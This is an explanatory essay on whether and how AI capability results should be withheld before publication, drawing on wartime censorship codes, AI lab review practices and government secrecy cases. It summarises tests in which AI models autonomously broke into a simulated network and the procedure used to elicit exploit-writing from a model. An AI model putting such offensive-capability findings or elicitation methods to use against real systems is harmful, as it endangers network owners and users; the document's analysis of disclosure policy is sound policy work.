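# Pre-publication review of AI capability results, and withholding them because they would help an enemy

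## What does the enemy-benefit test ask, and where does it come from?

Pre-publication review is a check on research before its release. Reviewers can clear the work, edit it, delay it or stop it. In artificial intelligence, they may work for the company that built a system or for a government that tests it. Among other things, they may check whether a finding would help an adversary, meaning a hostile state, a criminal or a terrorist. Companies also keep results from commercial competitors, but that is a separate matter. The enemy-benefit test is the rule that information should stay unpublished if publishing it would help an adversary. The name is a plain description, as the field has no settled term for the rule. The rule is much older than AI, and American radio stations worked under a version of it in the Second World War.

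In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a finding of the kind the enemy-benefit test concerns. It had set OpenAI's language models to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were given only the objective of recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the company's research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but took longer and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

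The better of these models was already on sale when AISI published its results on 1 December. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a pre-launch version between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month. However, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled, while OpenAI's public versions have them switched on. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.

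AISI chose to publish the figure when it could have passed it privately to the agencies that defend British networks. In June, White House officials had told its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop issuing public assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. One joint assessment with AISI came out in July, but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It is hard to tell whether anyone in Washington applied an enemy-benefit test, because the June account mentions national-security concerns but also describes officials competing for control of model testing.

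### Four things that someone might publish

AISI's figure is a capability result, which is a finding that an AI system can or cannot do a given task, together with the evidence for it. People discussing "publishing AI research" often confuse capability results with three closely related things.

A method is the knowledge of how someone built a system or made it perform, such as the recipe for training it. An artefact is the thing itself, which might be code, data, a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how the model behaves). Access is permission to use a system that stays on somebody else's computers. For example, OpenAI's customers have access to GPT-6.2 Astra but don't have its weights.

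Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains how the categories came to blur. In a typical project, researchers train a model using a modified technique, measure it on standard tasks and report the scores in a paper. They then upload their code, which they see as something like a biologist's lab notebook, because other people need it to repeat the experiment. Often they upload the model too, since a description is not as good as the model itself. This is ordinary scientific practice, but AI researchers build the objects they study, so other people can put those objects to use in a way they could not use a photograph of a new beetle species.

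So a reason to withhold one of the four may not apply to the others. A working exploit lets a person with little skill do something he could not do before. The statement that a model succeeded in twelve runs out of twelve does not give him that ability, although he may learn from it which model to try. A training method helps only someone with the computers and staff to use it. A provider can monitor access for misuse and cut a user off, but nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded.

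The July assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered a model that anyone could already download. The model would still have been available if the British and American governments had suppressed their result.

### The broadcasters' question

The 1 December edition of the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) includes a question for broadcasters to ask themselves: "Is this information of value to the enemy?" President Roosevelt had set up the office in December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its director, Byron Price, previously executive news editor of the Associated Press, took the job on the understanding that censorship of the domestic press and radio would remain voluntary. The office issued its first code in January 1942 and revised it several times.

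If the answer was yes, the station should not use the item. If the answer was doubtful, the station should check the item against the rest of the Code, which is mostly a list. Sixteen lettered headings cover the news, including weather, ships, planes, fortifications, war production and prisoners, and most are detailed. The heading on ships, for instance, covers identity, location, port of departure, ports of call, cargo and time of arrival, with an exception for merchant vessels on the Great Lakes. A manager who still could not decide could consult the office at any hour.

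Every request on the list allowed a station to broadcast the information once an "appropriate authority" had authorised it, and for several headings the Code names the authority. For damage from a land attack on the continental United States, it was the commanding officer in the combat zone or the Army's public relations bureau; for escaped prisoners of war, it was the War Department or the FBI. The office's stated reason was that timing matters in war and the government was in the best position to judge it. Robert Hanyok (2002), in a review of *Secrets of Victory*, Michael Sweeney's history of the office, writes that the arrangement also kept the censors out of many quarrels. For example, Eisenhower, the Supreme Allied Commander, made the decision to let reporters print the story of General Patton slapping a soldier with battle fatigue. The arrangement also left decisions with people who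 might have their own reasons to prefer silence. Sweeney suggests that Roosevelt used the rules about his own movements to conceal his infirmity during the 1944 election.

Broadcasters could also appeal. Anyone who received a request from any official in the country that seemed unreasonable or out of line with the Code could take it to the Office of Censorship at once, though the office complained that too few people did.

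The system relied on cooperation, but with a threat of government action in the background. According to Hanyok, the civilian censors could not cut material before publication or punish anyone. They could, however, publish the names of offenders, and the Justice Department could prosecute under the Espionage Act. The censors had more power over radio. The Attorney General advised Price early in 1942 that he had almost unlimited authority over broadcasting, though Price preferred not to use it. The 1943 Code also reserved for the office the job of removing from the air any foreign-language broadcaster it judged a danger to the war effort.

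Newspapers had their own code, with a slightly different question. The June 1942 version, printed in full in Summers (1942), *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio*, advises editors to test each item in a story by asking, "Is this information I would like to have if I were the enemy?" This is a useful exercise but a very demanding standard, because an enemy would like to have almost any information, including confirmation of what he already knows.

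### Three readings of one question

"Of value to the enemy" can mean at least three things, and they give different answers.

On the any-value reading, the reviewer asks only whether the adversary could use the information. On the added-value reading, she asks whether publication would add to what the adversary already has or could easily get. On the net-value reading, she asks whether that addition outweighs what everyone else gains from knowing. Each successive reading allows more to be published but requires the reviewer to know more.

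The weather is a good subject to try them on, because news of it accounted for about half of all breaches of the codes. In August 1942 Eleanor Roosevelt told readers of her newspaper column that she had received "a very stern letter" for describing the weather on her travels, and that she would no longer say whether it was raining where she was.

Suppose that an announcer at a ball game on the Atlantic coast mentions rain and a south-west wind. A submarine commander or someone planning an air raid can use that. On the any-value reading, which rules out anything of any use to an enemy, the remark stays off the air. The radio code of June 1942 had a similar effect. It called for stations to drop all weather data and included a specific warning for sports reporters.

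Under the added-value reading, the answer depends on where the enemy is. A commander close enough inshore to watch the rain learns nothing from hearing about it, because the weather is already visible to him without a leak or a theft, but a commander several hundred miles out learns the conditions on a coast he cannot see. To apply this reading, the announcer needs some idea of who is listening and what they know, which he cannot find out from a press box.

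If the rain were the edge of a hurricane, the distant submarine would still gain from the broadcast, but people in the storm's path would have a chance to get out of the way. On the net-value reading, the station should probably broadcast the warning. In March 1942, tornadoes killed hundreds of people, and stations in Memphis could not discuss them. The office then allowed emergency bulletins that had official approval, an exception that remained in the 1943 Code. By then the general ban on discussing the weather had also ended. Stations could mention rain again, but the office asked them to leave out wind direction, barometric pressure and any forecast that the Weather Bureau had not released.

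Read literally, the broadcasters' question is an any-value test, but the rules around it are less strict, and the other readings appear throughout the documents that Summers collected. The 1942 codes used added-value reasoning when they exempted several kinds of news about ships and planes if the information had already come out abroad. For radio, and in most cases for newspapers, the exemption held only if the report gave its origin. Presumably this was to avoid official confirmation, which is a statement by a body in a position to know that something already reported or suspected is true. (An American station was not such a body, but a listener in Berlin might assume that it had asked one.) The office also judged each request to report a storm by how much the enemy would benefit, not just whether it would. The government's own news policies, which Summers reprints, reflect a net-value judgment,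 because they allowed details of war contracts to go to the subcontractors and utilities that needed them, even though general publication would have helped spies and saboteurs.

The station manager had only the crude question to answer, which he could do in a few seconds. Harder questions went to officials, who knew more about what the enemy had and could weigh the benefit to the enemy against what the public needed. An any-value test makes more sense as the first stage of such a system than as the whole of it. Without the list, the authority who can release things and the right of appeal, the test amounts to an instruction to suppress nearly everything of interest.

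### From weather reports to AI models

Applying the question to AI requires four more terms. The first is a learned system, whose behaviour results from training on data. Its designers did not write out that behaviour, so they discover much of what the system can do by testing it. Predictions about its abilities can be wrong. AISI, for example, had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

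Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting it well, giving it tools, training it further or letting it use more computation. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Both affect the score, so a capability result always applies to a particular model, harness and token limit. For one set of short hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a simple harness and a deliberate limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. These conditions keep the results comparable from year to year but understate what the models can do. In its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

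An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, has trained parameters that anyone can download. Such models trail the best closed ones, though not by much. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

The three readings can be tested on Zero Energy. On the any-value reading, AISI should have withheld the result, because a criminal group can certainly use the news that one particular model breaks into a hardened network for $168. The added-value reading gives a less clear answer. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, as Diario TI notes, so the group had good reason to suspect that they could do something like this. But it could not have checked by buying a subscription, because the version on sale has safeguards that the tested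 version lacked.

The net-value reading also counts the benefit to defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks, published a post alongside AISI's report. It told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to patch systems that must stay exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. The agency could have given the same advice without the figure, but a security manager would have had less evidence to support a request for the money to follow it.

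## How do AI companies decide what to publish?

AISI tests models from outside, but most capability results come from the company that built the model, and that company decides whether to disclose them. Outsiders know little about how companies decide, and most of the evidence comes from former staff, anonymous employees and a few company statements. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all review at least some research before release, but neither they nor OpenAI appear to have published a general policy on who reviews research, on what grounds, and whether decisions can be appealed. Anthropic has, however, published detailed rules for one kind of finding, flaws in other people's software.

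### What happens to a finished paper

The fullest account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's edge in AI.

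DeepMind researchers need approval before publishing a paper. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management held some papers back for up to six months and refused others. The refusals covered sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the six-month embargo applied to work that DeepMind considered "strategic". One researcher doubted that the company would publish its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, today. Who decides that a paper is strategic, and by what criteria, is not public.

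DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with the academic world, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

A month before the Financial Times story, Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, had left DeepMind over the same issue. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that approval to publish had become considerably harder to obtain over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed the laboratory's leaders and praised his immediate managers. He also wrote that scientific papers should not be hedged like legal briefs, which suggests that reviewers asked for wording changes as well as delays. He chose not to publish his specific complaints, so it is hard to tell how heavily the reviewers edited.

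Outsiders have not described a formal way to appeal a refusal at DeepMind, if one exists. By contrast, a radio station manager who received an unreasonable request in 1943 could take it to the Office of Censorship. OpenAI says its policy on raising concerns protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules (OpenAI, 2026). This might help a researcher who thinks a refusal conceals a danger, but the policy is meant for whistleblowers and doesn't provide a procedure for reviewing papers.

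Researchers who complain in public may also be breaking their contracts. In late 2026 some of DeepMind's British staff protested a clause that barred them for life from criticising Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires, but existing contracts still contain it. Clauses like this may be one reason so few researchers describe internal review under their own names.

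### Whose gain worries the company?

Most of DeepMind's reported refusals to publish concern competitors. A paper that makes Gemini look weak might help OpenAI win customers, but it would probably be of little use to a terrorist. The six-month embargo also looks more like commercial lead time than a security measure. It gives a product team half a year before competitors can read about an idea, but a hostile state could probably still use the idea after the delay. A delay protects people from an adversary mainly when somebody uses the time to prepare a defence, and the accounts of DeepMind's embargo include no such preparation.

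Sometimes both grounds could apply to the same paper. DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly including a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A criminal could use such a paper, so a reviewer applying the enemy-benefit test might well have delayed it. But ITdaily says DeepMind blocked work of this kind because it did not want to seem hostile. In DeepMind's defence, *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the Financial Times story, mentions the lab's practice of responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish.

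Whether and when the paper can come out depends largely on the reviewers' reason for withholding it. If they were worried about criminals, it could come out once OpenAI had fixed the flaws. If they were worried about offending a competitor, a fix would make no difference, and the paper might never come out.

Competition was also a reason for Meta's change of policy. In 2025 The Information reported that FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, would have to put its work through an additional review before publication. Meta wanted the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help other companies. Some members saw this as a loss of freedom, and Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory, talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*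 also mentions the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs, so the review may not have been LeCun's only grievance. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing. This and the staff's account could both be true, because an extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without blocking any.

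The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. His remark shows that he felt constrained, but not what the company's rules were. The article also covers a later dispute over the company's economic research.

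Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly also wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Unless a contract limits such control to genuine trade secrets, a company could use it to stop an evaluator from publishing an embarrassing result.

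In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave another reason for withholding research, unrelated to competitors or adversaries. The company said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It did publish its safety research, but safety and capability research are hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful, and so more valuable to sell.

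Anthropic's staff say the company decides case by case, weighing the safety benefit of publishing a piece of research against the risk that it will accelerate AI capabilities. The company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and it sends difficult cases to a formal review. Staff have declined to detail what they consider safe to release because they think doing so would be irresponsible. The method resembles the net-value reading of the enemy-benefit test, except that anyone who might build a more powerful system takes the place of the adversary.

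Carlini, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, described a similar practice there. As he understood it, the company published safety research, because it thought safety should not be a competitive advantage, but did not publish its work on training the best models or designing products. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether other researchers would get the same assurances.

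### Conjecture's written policy

One has to look to a much smaller company for a detailed written procedure. Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, published its internal "infohazard" policy in 2022, leaving out only its information-security arrangements. An infohazard is information that does harm if it spreads. The policy covers only information that would hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

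Conjecture's staff had to hide code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. They also had to hide that the company was using, or even interested in, a published technique for this purpose. Anyone could already read about the technique, but the company thought its interest would draw more attention to it.

Each project has one of three levels of disclosure:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about it. The list can include outsiders.
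- **Private:** particular groups may know about it, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another laboratory, but nobody may publish it.
- **Public:** anyone may know about it, though staff should still use discretion.

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about the project and which facts they may share more widely. Staff should pass on information about these projects by word of mouth where possible. The company limits how many people know about each one because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and their lapses are independent, there is about a 21% chance that all of them will keep it (0.95³⁰). That chance rises to 74% if each person is 99% reliable and falls to 4% if each is 90% reliable.

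When a project starts at Conjecture, its leader meets the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what information the project covers, where it is already written down, who knows about it and who should know. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator should agree immediately unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to do so.

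Under Conjecture's policy, a secret project can become private only if the coordinator and every project member agree. To make a private project public, every member must agree, and they must also consult trusted people outside the company and win the approval of a strong majority. (Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy.) Making information more secret is possible but awkward. The company advises against trying to make public information private, because nobody can recall it, and warns that the attempt may attract attention.

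The leader, the current members and the coordinator also decide whether to share a secret with a new person. If a member objects, the coordinator decides, and he can veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts. He also judges whether a leak was deliberate, and if it was, the company dismisses the person responsible. If he is the suspect, the next executive in a fixed order of succession judges the case instead.

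Under Conjecture's policy, one request is usually enough to make a new project secret, and one member can stop it from ever becoming public. The company designed it this way because it believed that a leak could be catastrophic and that telling anyone gives information more chances to spread. But a harmless result could stay hidden because one person on the project is nervous about it. The policy provides for quarterly reviews but sets no date on which a secret expires. It also depends heavily on the chief executive, though the outside advisers would have given people with no stake in the company some influence over publication.

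### Publishing the result without the system

A company can publish a finding while withholding the model that produced it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues say that deciding whether to share findings, methods and models is difficult for any laboratory. Three releases show how much companies have differed in which of these they shared.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. It published the capability results immediately, in a paper with the model's test scores and some samples of its writing, but delayed the full model's release by nine months. At first it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading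 news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and let selected research groups study the full model. In November it released the full model's weights and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained and released a model of the same size.

By 2026 the leading companies routinely kept the weights of their best models private, so the remaining decision was who could use the models. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The company also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model and its test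 results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time it had published a model card without making the model available commercially.

Anthropic gave a security reason for the limited release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the most worrying result of internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack.

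The public claims about the model were detailed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. In one experiment, using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

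They also explained how they had got the model to perform this well. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Anyone with a comparable model could copy this procedure, so Anthropic was relying on restricting access to the model, not on keeping the method secret.

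It did keep most of the flaws secret, because more than 99% of them still had no patch. The researchers fully explained a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, because the system's developers had fixed the bug. They also described the type of error behind an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared computer, but did not name the product.

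The researchers admitted that some of their claims were therefore difficult to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes for various flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document, but changing even one letter would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company hasn't changed it since publishing the hash. Until then, the hash is not evidence that the flaw is real.

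### Rules with a clock

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these hashes. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, outsiders see only the hash and the date of the commitment. After that, they can also see the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. The name of the software and the type of bug appear when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, so the company cannot delete its mistakes unnoticed. The commitment dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

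By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had patched 629 of them, about one in eight. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real, but most of the 5,087 reported flaws had gone to maintainers without that review and may include false alarms.

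The ledger also lets outsiders see when Anthropic is late in revealing a flaw. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck found ten flaws that Anthropic had not revealed by the 90-day deadline.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. The target will be 30 days for serious cases and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator and still publishes when the time runs out.

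A disclosure deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw promptly, which matters because attackers may find it on their own. But if maintainers continue to patch at the rate seen so far, a shorter deadline could make many unfixed flaws public, and attackers could read the details too. Anthropic has reserved the right to wait longer if it sees a compelling security reason.

After a patch comes out, the company generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, because many users will not have installed the patch yet. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public, which follows the added-value reading of the enemy-benefit test. It may also publish early if this would materially help defenders against attacks in progress, which follows the net-value reading. Reviewers can apply both readings fairly easily to a software flaw, because they know what the flaw is,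 who can repair it and whether a repair exists.

According to Tech Brew, Glasswing's partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements that originally covered the programme, and Anthropic later loosened them so that important information could reach more defenders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme left out most of the bodies that supervise banks.

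### Evidence that anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets software check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Mathematics makes it unusually easy to publish evidence of a model's capability while withholding the model. Anyone can check a Lean proof by computer without access to the model that wrote it, and a proof about prime numbers would not help an attacker. Anthropic did not have this option with most of its findings about Mythos Preview, because the best evidence that a model can break into a browser is a working exploit, which attackers could use. However, a correct proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve or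 how much computation it used, so 722 manuscripts alone cannot establish how reliable the model is.

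## How do governments review research before publication?

A government usually has to deal with scientists it does not employ, whereas a company can order its employees not to publish. The US government has little legal power over outside scientists. With two exceptions, federal officials cannot classify information that people produce outside the government's own secrecy system, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security*. Three well-known American reviews, of papers on nuclear fission, cryptography and influenza, therefore relied on the scientists' cooperation.

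### The physicists' silence

In 1940, while the United States was still neutral, American physicists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a nuclear bomb possible. They feared that their papers would give Germany's bomb project crucial information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. A joint committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council worked to restrict publication on the subject, and during the war it persuaded scientific journals to cooperate.

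Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938 and published the discovery, so the Americans could hide only what they learned afterwards. Withholding those later results therefore made sense under the added-value reading of the enemy-benefit test, which counts only what a publication would add to the enemy's knowledge.

The physicists' silence also unintentionally alerted a Soviet scientist, G. N. Flyorov, who noticed that research on fission had disappeared from the journals. Without reading any secret papers, he correctly concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Bellovin's *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by a computer security researcher, suggests that this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead with a bomb. That is hard to establish, since Soviet spies were also passing on secrets from the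 American project.

People in a busy field will notice when papers stop appearing, even if a reviewer can hide what the papers contain. Conjecture's rule against revealing even an interest in a published technique deals with the same problem. A small start-up can follow such a rule more easily than a whole profession can, because few people are watching for what a start-up doesn't publish.

### Cryptography and the NSA

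The second review concerned cryptography, which, when done well, makes it harder for the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept foreign communications. In the 1960s and 1970s, the NSA tried to suppress knowledge of cryptography outside the agency, including research by university scientists who had never worked for it. As Bellovin points out, this raised obvious constitutional problems, and the agency called for a dialogue instead.

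The American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, which recommended a voluntary review system around 1981. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to leave something out but could not require it.

The system failed to stop research or even slow it. Far more information about cryptography is public now than when the review began. Bellovin accepts that this may have hurt the NSA's intelligence-gathering but thinks the country gained overall. In the 1990s, for instance, criminals copied the identities of other people's mobile phones, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls, until phone companies adopted cryptographic checks that eliminated the attack. Bellovin also cites the history of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis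 invented it in secret at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and later told Whitfield Diffie, one of the academics who developed it in public, "You did more with it than we did."

These gains are easier to see than the losses. Anyone can point to a safer phone, but only the NSA knows which foreign messages it could no longer read. Outsiders who judge the review a failure are therefore doing so without knowing what was lost.

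### When the government could give orders

Inventors who applied for patents had less choice than cryptographers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to impose a secrecy order when a defence agency requested one. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes how the agency's head only had to believe that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". To dissuade the agency, the Patent Office could do little more than argue that the invention was already public. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

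These secrecy orders tended to last. At the end of 1958 there were 6,149 in force, and for the next 20 years the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. The committee gives the example of radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975. Inventors had a right to compensation, but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had rejected ten.

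One of the committee's cases shows why a reviewer might treat a product differently from the method for making it. During the Second World War, the Navy had a copper-based paint that let its ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. A Navy lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and make it within a reasonable time. But he thought a patent application for the paint should be secret, because the application would explain how to make it. Years later, the Navy developed another paint that could keep hulls clear of barnacles for up to five years, which it advertised, patented without a secrecy order and licensed to 24 companies.

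### The flu papers

Biologists had little experience of security review before the terrorist attacks of 2001. Afterward, several papers alarmed officials, including one by a team at Stony Brook, New York, that had assembled working poliovirus from mail-order chemical sequences. The Congressional Research Service recounts that when the journal *PNAS* decided to publish an article on weaknesses in the milk supply, a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services could only express regret. He added that his department would have to deal with the consequences if the journal was wrong.

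The US Department of Health and Human Services set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on "dual-use" research, which people could use for good or harm. In late 2011 the board considered two papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. The researchers had altered the virus so that it could spread directly between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. The board recommended that the researchers publish the result but leave out crucial details of the method.

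This seemingly sensible compromise depended on getting the details to everyone who needed them, including public health officials, who had to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, said that well over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts should have the information. He doubted that more than ten people could keep it secret. He also argued that the work required a sophisticated laboratory and a specialist team, and that terrorists could more easily collect dangerous viruses from the wild. Fouchier was not neutral, because he wanted to publish his own paper, but the board still had to answer his practical objection that too many people needed the details for them to stay secret.

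About 20 years earlier, Bellovin had discovered a way to attack the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. He showed his paper to trusted colleagues and to CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to security problems, but did not publish it. The attack eventually appeared in the wild, and he never learned whether someone had leaked it, stolen it or discovered it independently. He concluded that he had been wrong to wait, because waiting had mainly delayed the development of defences.

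In March 2012, after seeing revised versions of the flu papers, the board reversed its advice and recommended publication. Both papers came out that year. The board could only advise, but its first recommendation delayed the papers for months.

### What the Soviet Union learned from American universities

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) is the most thorough attempt to measure what an adversary gains from open research. A panel of the national academies of science, engineering and medicine wrote it when the Department of Defense was trying to restrict what foreign students and scientists could hear in classrooms and at conferences. The department feared that the Soviet Union was building its weapons with American science.

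The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that a significant part of this had damaged American security. But when it examined cases where the United States had lost critical technology, nobody could show it a documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The more serious losses came through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third countries.

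The panel also considered why papers had done so little damage. Soviet weapons designers were conservative and slow to adopt new science. The Soviet researchers best able to understand an American paper often worked apart from the designers, in a secretive system that limited what groups could share. Papers also rarely teach the practical skill needed to make something. The panel called this skill "know-how" and thought people learn it mainly by working alongside those who have it.

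An absence of documented cases does not prove that there were none. The panel warned that Soviet collection efforts were growing and becoming better organised, and it thought that campuses could become more attractive targets as university research moved closer to manufacturing. Its members also came from institutions that benefit from openness. Even so, the panel had examined actual losses, so its conclusion carries more weight than a general argument for or against secrecy.

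It recommended no restriction on access to or communication of university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
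- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

Few technologies would qualify, because each had to meet every criterion. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of a single immune protein, was developing quickly but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was a mature field. The panel thought part of microelectronics belonged in a grey area, where research might need some limits but not full classification.

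For government-funded work in the grey area, the panel suggested a short review. A researcher would send the manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency could ask for changes within 60 days but could not order them, and the university would keep the right to publish. The agency would also have to regularly count the restrictions it imposed, so that officials could see whether they were using them too often. The government would keep its separate power to classify research it had paid for.

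Advanced AI fits the first two criteria fairly well. The fourth is much harder to meet, because companies in several countries build capable models and some, such as the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, release the weights. The criteria also concern whole technologies, while a test score alone transfers very little know-how. This suggests that reviewers should worry more about methods than about capability results.

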